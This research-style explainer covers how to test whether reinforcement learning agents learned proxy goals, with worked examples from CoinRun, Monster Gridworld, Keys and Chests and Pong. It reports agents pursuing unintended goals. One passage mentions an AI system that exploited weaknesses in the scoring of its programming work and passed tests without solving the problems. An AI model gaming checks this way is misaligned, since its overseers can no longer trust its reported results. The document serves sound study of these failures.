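# Testing whether an agent learned a proxy goal by varying the environment features it may have latched onto

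## Why success on familiar levels does not show which goal an agent learned

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Suppose designers train an agent to collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent may learn to run right instead. As long as the coin stays on the right, nobody can tell which goal the agent learned by watching it. Researchers therefore guess at the unintended goal, change the environment so that this goal and the intended one call for different behaviour, and observe what the agent does.

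### Reinforcement learning and generated levels

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, which the training algorithm adjusts so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The designers write the reward but not the goal, which, if the policy has one, is a result of these adjustments.

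Training increases the return, which is the total reward in an episode (one playthrough), usually with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, a 10-point coin adds about 9.5 to the return when the agent reaches it after 50 steps, and about 6.1 after 500.

A level is one instance of an environment, with the platforms, monsters and coin in particular places. Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents on the same levels, which left open whether the agents had learned to play or had memorised sequences of moves. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a collection of 16 arcade-style games, to settle this question. A program generates the levels and varies the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training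 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. The researchers also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels. Those agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, the first of the Procgen games, to measure whether an agent's skill carries over to unseen levels. The agent controls a character that starts on the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin on the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin, or uses up 1,000 time steps. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin. The same generator produced the training and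 test levels, so the coin was on the far right in both.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random reachable spot, and let the agent play without further training. It still got past the enemies and obstacles capably, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

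An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it, because the coin often lies in its path. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's result is little evidence that it was trying to collect coins. In one of their examples, the trained agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same behaviour with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten training runs, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one set-up.

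### A wrong goal, a lost skill and a bad reward

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as when an agent in a changed environment earns low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". The goal it appears to pursue, here running right, is a proxy goal: it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Under the definition Shah and colleagues use, a policy has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires it, so the claim that an agent "has the goal of running right" is a claim about what it does.

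*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues formally define acting towards a goal, but their definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward has to be. This omission matters little when an agent hops against a wall beside an uncollected coin, but it matters more in borderline cases.

An agent can also do badly in a new environment because its skills break down. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it can find out the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently followed that bot around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse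 than a random policy. Only the behaviour with the misleading bot is goal misgeneralization. Safety researchers care about the distinction because a confused agent usually ends up with a reward near zero, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can score far below zero.

A badly written reward is another separate fault, though it can also lead an agent to pursue something nobody wanted. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and so hides things in the wrong cabinets. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes a real case in which an AI system exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and passed the tests without solving the problems. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how well the agent does on the reward as written: both of these systems do well,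 while an agent that runs past the coin does poorly. The reward in CoinRun is correct, since the agent receives it only for getting the coin. Rewriting it more carefully would have changed nothing, because in training the agent collected its 10 points every time it ran successfully to the right.

### What has to be in place for the failure to occur

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to learn a proxy goal. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to produce robust skill. Otherwise the agent memorises moves, as the agents on the fixed sequence of Procgen levels did, and fails in a new environment. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later. The correlation in training almost follows from the description of the case, because the policy earns high reward there, so any goal that fits its behaviour must correlate with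 the reward.

Procgen's variety helps to meet the diversity condition, but it does not protect against learning a proxy goal. A hundred thousand CoinRun levels differ in terrain and monsters, but the coin is in the same place in all of them. Varying the coin's position does help. The agents improved greatly once Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

These conditions are easy to meet, since almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. They are also not sufficient, since an agent could meet both and still learn to go for the coin. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that rest on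 simpler features than the intended goal or offer more frequent feedback. Running right is plausibly simpler because the direction is the same in every level, whereas the coin is a small object that the network has to pick out of a picture 64 pixels wide.

### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

Researchers usually test a trained agent on new levels from the generator that made its training levels. This is a good way to catch memorisation, but it cannot show whether the agent learned to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level, because the same actions achieve both goals in every such level.

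Langosco and colleagues supply a formula that makes the point exact. Write p(run | goal) for the probability that an agent with a given goal would produce the observed run, and call the plausibility of the goal before any observation its prior. After the run, the plausibility of the goal is proportional to p(run | goal) × prior. To compare two goals, divide one such product by the other:

odds after the run = odds before the run × p(run | get the coin) / p(run | go right)

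If both goals make every run equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million runs leave the odds unchanged. The evaluator's judgment then rests entirely on their prior, which will probably lean towards coins if they wrote the reward with coins in mind. The two goals are especially hard to tell apart in CoinRun because the level ends the moment the agent touches the coin, so training-like levels never show what the agent does at the right-hand end when there is no coin there.

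*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) points out that training gives no signal against a proxy goal on levels where every best way of pursuing the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It also considers training sets in which a few levels do distinguish the two goals. If returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and α is the share of these distinguishing levels, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of them and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If one level in a thousand has a displaced coin, the shortfall is at most 0.001. Real training stops short of the optimum anyway, and a gap this small can easily be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the shortfall. An agent can therefore have an almost perfect average score without ever pursuing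 the coin itself.

### The test, and the proxy that nobody suspected

Useful evidence has to come from levels where the goals disagree, and somebody has to build them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name a suspect, that is, a proxy goal which would explain the agent's success in training. For CoinRun this was "go right".
2. Change a parameter of the environment so that the suspect and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues changed the position of the coin.
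3. Watch the trained agent in the altered levels, with no further training.
4. Score the runs by how often the agent does what each goal calls for, allowing for coins that it hits by accident.

Testing agents in unfamiliar levels would reveal little about their goals if they behaved erratically there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give good evidence that they need not. They trained agents in small mazes in more than 100 different ways, each time rewarding them for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and then tested them in mazes with over 250 unfamiliar pairs of objects. The training objective did not determine which object an agent should prefer. Even so, when Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on an agent's choices in some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent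 choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. In these toy mazes, at least, changing the level reveals a stable preference and not just noise.

The CoinRun result remains the standard illustration. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as their example of how an AI system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training, and *Institutional AI* (2026) calls it the "classic CoinRun experiment". Accounts differ slightly on what the agent learned, though. Bengio and colleagues say that it goes to the place where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had learned to move right, and they pointed out that heading for the tall wall at the end of the level would look the same. Moving the coin provides evidence against "get the coin" but does not distinguish between these three explanations. Langosco and colleagues distinguished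 between the wall and the rightward direction with a further experiment, in which the agent could pass through the end wall. They could design that experiment only because they had considered the wall as a possible goal.

It is an open question how well this method works when nobody suspects the proxy that an agent learned. A test may expose such a proxy by luck. Moving the coin, for example, would have exposed a wall-seeking agent even if the investigators had thought only of "go right". But a proxy tied to a feature that no one varies will still look like the intended goal. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety as a core difficulty, and they give a hypothetical example from outside games. An assistant learns to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she likes to meet her friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book what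 she prefers or just to book restaurants. Its developers could vary the friends, the cuisine and the time of day for months without finding out which, unless they also thought to vary whether there was a pandemic.

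## Listing the proxy goals an agent might have learned

Before investigators can build a level that reveals which goal an agent learned, they need a list of candidate goals, both intended and proxy, that might explain its behaviour. Most investigators make this list by looking through the training levels for anything that coincides with the reward. A newer method uses data on many similar agents to predict which goal an agent will learn from a given course of training.

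### Features that coincide with the reward

The simplest way to list the goals an agent might have learned is to write down everything that is always true when the reward arrives. When the CoinRun agent earns its reward, it is touching a coin, but it has also been travelling right, is far from its starting point and is about to end the level. In the version with the end wall, it is also next to that wall.

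We can rule out some candidate goals because an agent pursuing them would have done badly in training. If its goal were just to end the level, it could run into the nearest monster. If its goal were to stay alive, it could stand still until the 1,000 steps ran out.

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applies the same filter to Monster Gridworld, a small game that Shah and colleagues built. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, unless it has picked up a shield, which destroys the monster and is used up. Training episodes last 25 steps, and monsters are present for almost all of that time. The post lists five possible goals:

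- collect apples
- collect shields
- collect both
- collect apples, and shields while there are monsters
- collect exactly five shields and then apples

The first two goals fail in training, and the other three might do about equally well. When Shah and colleagues let the agent play for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and picked up fewer apples as a result, but it didn't favour shields as strongly as it could have. They place its goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are around, so a short list of distinct goals can miss the one that fits best.

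Features that never change in training also belong on the list, even if they have no obvious connection with the reward. Besides the absence of a pandemic, Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. An investigator can probably list most of the constant features of a simple video game, but a list for an assistant working in the real world would never be complete.

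Langosco and colleagues sort the proxies in their experiments into four kinds, which can serve as a checklist. The first is a direction, such as moving right in CoinRun. The second is a location. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The third kind can arise when several visual features identify the target. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. The fourth is an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means to the intended goal, like the keys that another agent hoarded when it was rewarded for opening chests.

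This checklist produces more candidate proxies than anyone can test, so investigators also need to judge which are likely. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler or more frequently rewarded, and they support this with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love, which are easier to pursue and give feedback much sooner. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who observed that an agent with limited experience or computing power will often earn more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy.

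The forum post gives a rough argument that training favors simple goals. A simple goal should need fewer of the network's parameters to take particular values, so more settings of the network would produce it, and training would be more likely to land on one of them. The post calls these ideas guesses and includes no experiments. A commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how simple they are, and the two-stage training experiments described below partly support that. Langosco and colleagues leave open which kinds of proxy an agent is most likely to learn.

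### Means that become ends

Instrumental goals deserve special suspicion because many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the one Langosco and colleagues used, train a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates a situation's value, which is the reward likely to follow from it. The algorithm strengthens actions that lead to situations of higher value, so it can reinforce picking up a key before the key has opened any chest. If keys are scarce in training, an agent that always seeks more keys does well, and it has little opportunity to learn that extra keys are worthless once it has enough.

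*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage can follow from confusing reward with value. Its example has three states: a waiting state with no reward, a stepping stone where the agent loses 1 point per step, and a goal worth M points. The agent can stay on the stepping stone or move to the goal, after which it returns to the waiting state. Each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε.

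Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose someone then mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5. Under this faulty reward, always moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while sitting on the stepping stone earns 5. The best policy under the faulty reward is therefore to sit there forever, which loses a point at every step under the true reward, as bad as any policy can do. Marklund and colleagues prove that when ε is small enough and M large enough, mixing even a little value into the reward has this result.

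They study faulty rewards, whereas in goal misgeneralization the reward is correct and the agent's learned goal is wrong. Their result applies only by analogy, but it suggests where to look. They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to the confusion. Its high-reward states are hard to revisit, and it has states with low reward but high value that the agent can visit often. In one of their real cases, an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An investigator can go through the steps that lead to the reward and ask which ones the agent could easily repeat or prolong.

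Three of the five main examples in Shah and colleagues' paper arguably fit this pattern. In the first, shields help an agent survive to collect apples. In the second, following another player helps an agent find the right order in which to visit the coloured spheres. In the third, a language model had to ask for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum, and it kept asking questions when there were no unknowns left.

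### Writing a suspicion as a reward function

A description such as "the agent likes going right" is too vague to test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, like Langosco and colleagues, define a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state. Investigators can then calculate a recorded run's proxy return, which is the total reward the agent would have earned if the proxy goal had been the reward function.

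The table does this for three candidates in CoinRun. It compares an agent that collects the coin with one that misses it and runs to the end wall, in a hypothetical level 60 units long with the coin moved to the middle. For simplicity, it ignores discounting and stops counting when the agent first reaches the wall.

| Candidate goal | Reward for each step | Total if the agent collects the coin | Total if the agent runs to the wall |
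|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 if the step ends at the coin, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Move right | Distance gained to the right, counting leftward movement as negative | 30 | 60 |
| Reach the end wall | 10 if the step ends beside the wall, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 |

Rewards can be compared only within a row, because doubling every reward in a row would leave the goal the same. In a training level, where the coin is beside the wall, one successful run would earn the maximum reward in all three rows.

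Writing the rule down requires choices that a verbal description leaves open. Suppose the "move right" rule rewarded steps to the right but gave no penalty for steps to the left. The best policy would be to move back and forth, and an agent that did this would have failed in training. Marklund and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for getting closer to its destination and it learned to ride in circles.

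The exact rule can also imply behaviour that nobody intended. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that cared only about moving right would do best to jump over a coin in the middle. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained shows no sign of this, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored the coin would have. "Move right" therefore summarises the agent's behaviour well, but the agent does not perfectly maximise the reward in the table.

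Goals can also be mixtures, which are harder to list because there are infinitely many of them. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In both training examples, she picks a non-stop flight over alternatives that each have a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices just as well, but an assistant with these weights would seek out expensive night flights. Every blend of the two sets of weights also fits. "Avoid stops" would be an obvious entry on a list of candidate goals, but a tester couldn't predict the preference for night flights from it.

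The mixture of goals an agent pursues may also change with the situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no apparent reason for choosing one over another. They explore the possibility that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. If so, the right entry on the list would be a rule for switching between goals, and investigators are unlikely to think of such a rule by looking at what coincides with the reward.

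### How researchers found their suspects

The published examples don't necessarily show that researchers are good at guessing proxies. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of theirs to display the failure, and that such examples are little evidence of how common it is. A member of the team later described the work from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong.

For Monster Gridworld, the researchers set out to produce an agent that kept collecting shields after it no longer needed them. This took a good deal of adjustment. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so they made the monsters faster. Producing a language model that asked needless questions was much easier, and their first attempt worked. They had reasoned that a system which must gather information to do its task might learn to treat gathering it as valuable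 in itself.

Other ideas failed, and the team left them out of the paper. For example, the team suspected that a language model that summarised news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but its behaviour seemed more odd than goal-directed.

In these cases the researchers first thought of a proxy and then looked for a system that would learn it. They could change the training until the agent did, and could drop the ideas that didn't work. Someone testing a finished agent can't do either. The published successes therefore show that reasoning about proxies can lead to real ones, but a guess about a given agent will probably be right less often than they suggest.

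Two of the examples arose without researchers deliberately trying to produce them. One was the agent that followed other players, which a colleague, Ed Hughes, pointed out to the team. The other was InstructGPT, a language model that gave advice on robbing a grocery store, although its trainers were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such answers. In both cases the odd behaviour could suggest a candidate proxy goal, but this doesn't help investigators who want to find the proxy before it causes trouble.

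Shah and colleagues would like to see more systematic work, such as an estimate of what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when varied. Investigators could use that estimate to judge how risky it is to leave a feature off the list.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young ask whether an agent's training history is enough to predict what it will pursue in new situations. In their 8-by-8 mazes, an agent earned 1 point for reaching its target object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 possible targets combined three colours with four shapes.

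They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, one of eight that were red or black. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all, for their main analysis. To fit and test their predictive model, they added 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298.

Each test maze contained two objects. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

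To check that these choices were consistent enough to count as preferences, they scored each object by the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties.

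Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents were drawn most strongly to crosses. For example, an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent also put colour first, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Its network and objects were different, so there seems to be no general rule that would let an investigator exclude colour from the list of possible proxy goals.

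Some of the proxy goals that the two-stage agents learned could not be guessed from the final training levels. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. Earlier training could also block later learning. When an agent had first trained on a red object of another shape, training on red crosses mainly strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Swapping the order of two targets that shared a feature could significantly change the final preferences. Anyone listing the possible proxy goals of an agent trained in several stages should therefore check the levels from every stage.

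Brown and Young then built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict these preferences without observing the agent. It describes each object by its colour and shape, and keeps a set of ten adjustable numbers, which together determine how much the simulated agent values each object. If the values of two objects are v_A and v_B, then

probability of reaching A first = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

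where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To simulate a stage of training, the model repeatedly nudges the ten numbers in the direction that makes reaching the target more likely, with a term that discourages complete certainty. A second stage starts from the numbers that the first one left behind, which is how early preferences can persist.

The model uses a table of similarities between features, fitted to the data from all the agents, to determine how much training on one object raises the value of another. If an agent starts out indifferent and trains fully on red crosses, the value of any object is the sum of the similarities between its two features and those of the red cross. This sum is about 12.6 for the red cross itself, 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.1 for a red ring, so the model predicts that the agent will value a blue cross 63% as much as its target and a red ring only 25% as much.

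Across all 298 agents, the model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases. To isolate the choice between the two objects, Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither, and the figure fell to 79.03%. They had fitted the model on data from these same agents, which could inflate both figures. But the model's average error was only slightly higher for agents held out of the fitting (0.153, compared with 0.151). When they fitted the model on one-stage agents and predicted two-stage ones, the error rose to 0.185, still about half the 0.368 that uniform guessing scores.

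Training history clearly helps predict an agent's choices. A version of the model given only the last training stage predicted 71.69% of the choices between two objects correctly, while a version given both stages but not their order predicted 78.58%, almost as many as the full model. Since order does matter for some agents, Brown and Young conclude that their model may not fully capture its effects. They also trained each agent only once, with a single type of network and training algorithm, so nobody knows how well the fitted similarities would apply to other systems.

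Such predictions get roughly one choice in five wrong, so they are better for deciding which candidate goals to test first than for ruling any out. They also require training and testing hundreds of related agents before the model can predict anything about a new one.

Both methods still require researchers to think of the right features. Armstrong and colleagues leave more of this to an algorithm, which generated two candidate rewards for CoinRun after it was given new levels without reward information. Brown and Young's model covers only the four colours and six shapes they gave it. They placed the objects at random, so training did not favour heading for a corner of the maze, but the model could not have represented that goal if an agent had learned it.

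## Building test levels where the proxy and the intended goal disagree

Once investigators have written a suspected proxy as a reward function, they can work out which levels would expose an agent that follows it. Many altered levels would not expose the agent, even if they look quite different from the training levels.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by how badly an agent could do on the intended goal while pursuing the proxy as well as possible. Their definitions use these symbols:

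- θ is a level and π is a policy.
- R is the intended goal and R̃ is the proxy goal, both written as reward functions.
- V^R(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ when R is the reward, and V^R̃(π; θ) is its average proxy return.
- argmax V^R(π; θ) is the set of policies with the highest possible return in that level.
- C is a number, zero or greater, that sets how large a loss has to be before it counts.

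A level is non-distinguishing if

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is possibly C-distinguishing if

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊄ arg-C-max V^R(π; θ)

where arg-C-max is the set of policies whose return is within C of the best. The condition is easier to read in terms of regret, which is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the policy earns. A level is possibly C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a regret greater than C.

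Every level falls into one of the two classes when C is 0. When C is larger, some levels fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy there reduces performance on the intended goal by too little to meet the threshold.

The definition includes the word "possibly" because there are often several equally good ways to pursue a proxy, and only one of them has to do badly on the intended goal. An agent that has learned the proxy may follow one of the others.

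### A mouse in a corridor

Suppose a mouse is in a corridor, with a corner 3 steps to its left and cheese 5 steps to its right. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 when the mouse first reaches the cheese, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the corner. The episode continues afterwards, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A reward on the first step is not discounted, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on step d gets 0.9^(d−1) under the intended goal.

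A policy that maximizes proxy return must go left first, which earns 0.9^2 = 0.81. After that, no proxy reward remains, so the mouse may do anything.

| What the mouse does | Steps to reach the cheese | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 5 | 0.9^4 = 0.656 | 0 |
| Visits the corner, then goes to the cheese | 11 | 0.9^10 = 0.349 | 0.307 |
| Visits the corner and stays there | Never reaches it | 0 | 0.656 |

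The definition is based on whichever proxy-optimal policy does worst on the intended goal, so this level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.656. It qualifies when C is 0.5, even though a mouse that went to the corner and then came back for the cheese would lose only 0.307.

If a wall seals off the corner, the level is still distinguishing by the definition but is an even less useful test. No policy can get any proxy return, so all policies are equally good for the proxy, including going straight to the cheese. A corner-seeking mouse might therefore get a perfect score. Testers should prefer levels where every way of pursuing the proxy lowers the score on the intended goal.

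Now suppose the cheese is 2 steps to the left, on the way to the corner. A mouse heading for the corner picks it up on the second step and earns 0.9, the best possible return. The cheese is no longer in the corner, but the mouse's regret is still 0, so we can't tell from its score whether its goal was the cheese or the corner.

Whether a level counts as distinguishing can depend on the rule for ending an episode. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese. Cheese lying across a corridor would therefore keep the mouse from reaching the corner, just as a wall would, and the level would count as distinguishing again.

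The discount matters too. Their experiments multiplied rewards by 0.999 per step, not 0.9, so the mouse that visits the corner first loses only about 0.006, too little for a tester to notice in an average return. It is safer to also record which place the mouse reaches first.

### What to change

The simplest change is to move the object that the agent is supposed to reach, as in CoinRun. The new position has to be reachable, or every agent will fail the level whatever goal it learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put a wall on each square with a probability of 25% and did not check that a path to the cheese existed, so some of their test levels were impossible. To account for this, they trained separate agents only on levels from the test generator and used those agents' scores as a rough estimate of the highest realistic return.

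Testers can separate two things that always appeared together in training. In Cheese on a Dish, another of the environments, the cheese and a dish share a square in training and occupy separate squares in the test. The mouse's input included six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to encourage it to latch on to the dish. Reaching either object ends the episode, so the mouse cannot visit the dish and then come back for the cheese. This makes the result much easier to interpret than in the corridor.

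Separating the features of a single object works in a similar way. Langosco and colleagues made their agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They left out mazes where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem, since touching the line first in those mazes would have shown nothing about which it preferred.

Levels of this kind can be informative even if the intended goal doesn't favor any choice. Brown and Young used 276 pairs of objects, and any one object appears in only 23 of them. In the other 253, an agent trained on that object alone had no correct choice, so its choices revealed its preferences but could not count as mistakes.

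Some proxies help an agent earn reward in training without matching the reward exactly. Testers can separate these from the intended goal by changing the ratio of proxy objects to rewarded ones. In Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

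Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simpler version with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The mouse can open at most three chests in either case. With 3 keys, every key opens a chest, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes little time. With 10 keys, the same mouse wastes time collecting keys it can't use, since only three of them can open a chest.

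Even so, they could classify these levels only approximately. Collecting a second key before opening the first chest may be the best plan if the detour is short, and all ten keys might lie on the shortest route between the chests. Their program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests to find the best possible return in a level. A cruder measure is the number of keys the mouse is carrying. Because there are at most three chests to open, a mouse holding more than three keys is probably overvaluing them.

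### Random placement and matched pairs

Placing the coin at random is easy and produces varied tests, but it changes several things at once. A coin in a new place may be closer to the start, harder to jump to or directly in the agent's path. If the agent does worse, the investigators can't immediately tell which difference is responsible.

A matched pair is two levels that are identical except for one feature, so their shared terrain, starting point and monsters can't explain a consistent difference in behaviour between them. Investigators can usually make a pair by running the level generator twice with the same seed, the number that determines its random choices, and changing one parameter between runs.

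Matching can also reduce the number of runs needed. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, sets out the standard formulas. Suppose two conditions have outcomes with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, which is positive if the outcomes tend to rise and fall together. With M runs in each condition, the variance of the estimated difference is

matched runs: (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / M

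independent runs: (σ₁² + σ₂²) / M

For example, suppose an agent reaches the coin in half of the levels under each condition, and the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.6. Both variances are then 0.25, and the covariance is 0.15. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 4.5 percentage points for matched levels and 7.1 for independent ones. Matching the precision of 100 pairs would take 250 independent runs per condition.

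This advantage depends on the covariance, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) points out in its review of the technique, which dates back at least to the 1950s. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds that matched runs are only as precise as independent ones when the correlation is zero. A negative correlation makes them less precise. This could easily happen in a corridor if the mouse starts at the same random point in both levels of a pair but the cheese is at opposite ends. The closer the mouse starts to the cheese in one level, the farther it starts from the cheese in the other, so a high return in one would tend to go with a low return in its partner. Matching would still rule out differences in layout as an explanation, but measuring the effect would take more runs.

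Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended the idea from pairs of levels to a set of 122 that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some of the trained agents did badly when the cheese was in particular positions, and an average over random levels would have hidden these blind spots. But because the levels all had the same walls, they can't show whether a blind spot comes from the position itself or from the walls around it, so a tester would want to repeat the test with other layouts.

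Random placement is still more likely than a matched pair to expose an unsuspected proxy by chance, because it varies many features together. A sensible plan would be to start with random levels, look for surprising failures, and then build matched pairs to find their causes.

### Keeping the task easy

A test level should be no harder than the training levels. If the coin is behind a difficult jump, an agent that misses it may have learned the intended goal but lack the skill to make the jump. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier tests on these grounds for using more complex versions of a game. They recommend simplifications, which they define as changes that don't lower human players' scores.

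Investigators can check that a change qualifies by asking people to play both versions, or by training a new agent on the altered version and seeing whether it does well. If the new agent does well, the altered game is learnable, though not necessarily as easy as the original.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-known test of this kind uses Pong, an Atari game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay, and the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 0.99. An agent can therefore position its own paddle correctly by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

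Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that their Pong agent had learned a proxy. It relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers could see this because the agent converts the screen into a list of objects and the distances between them, then chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. They suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

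To check whether ordinary neural networks had the same weakness, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. But seeing the opponent isn't necessary for good play, because when the researchers removed it from the readable agents' list of objects and retrained the agents, they could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

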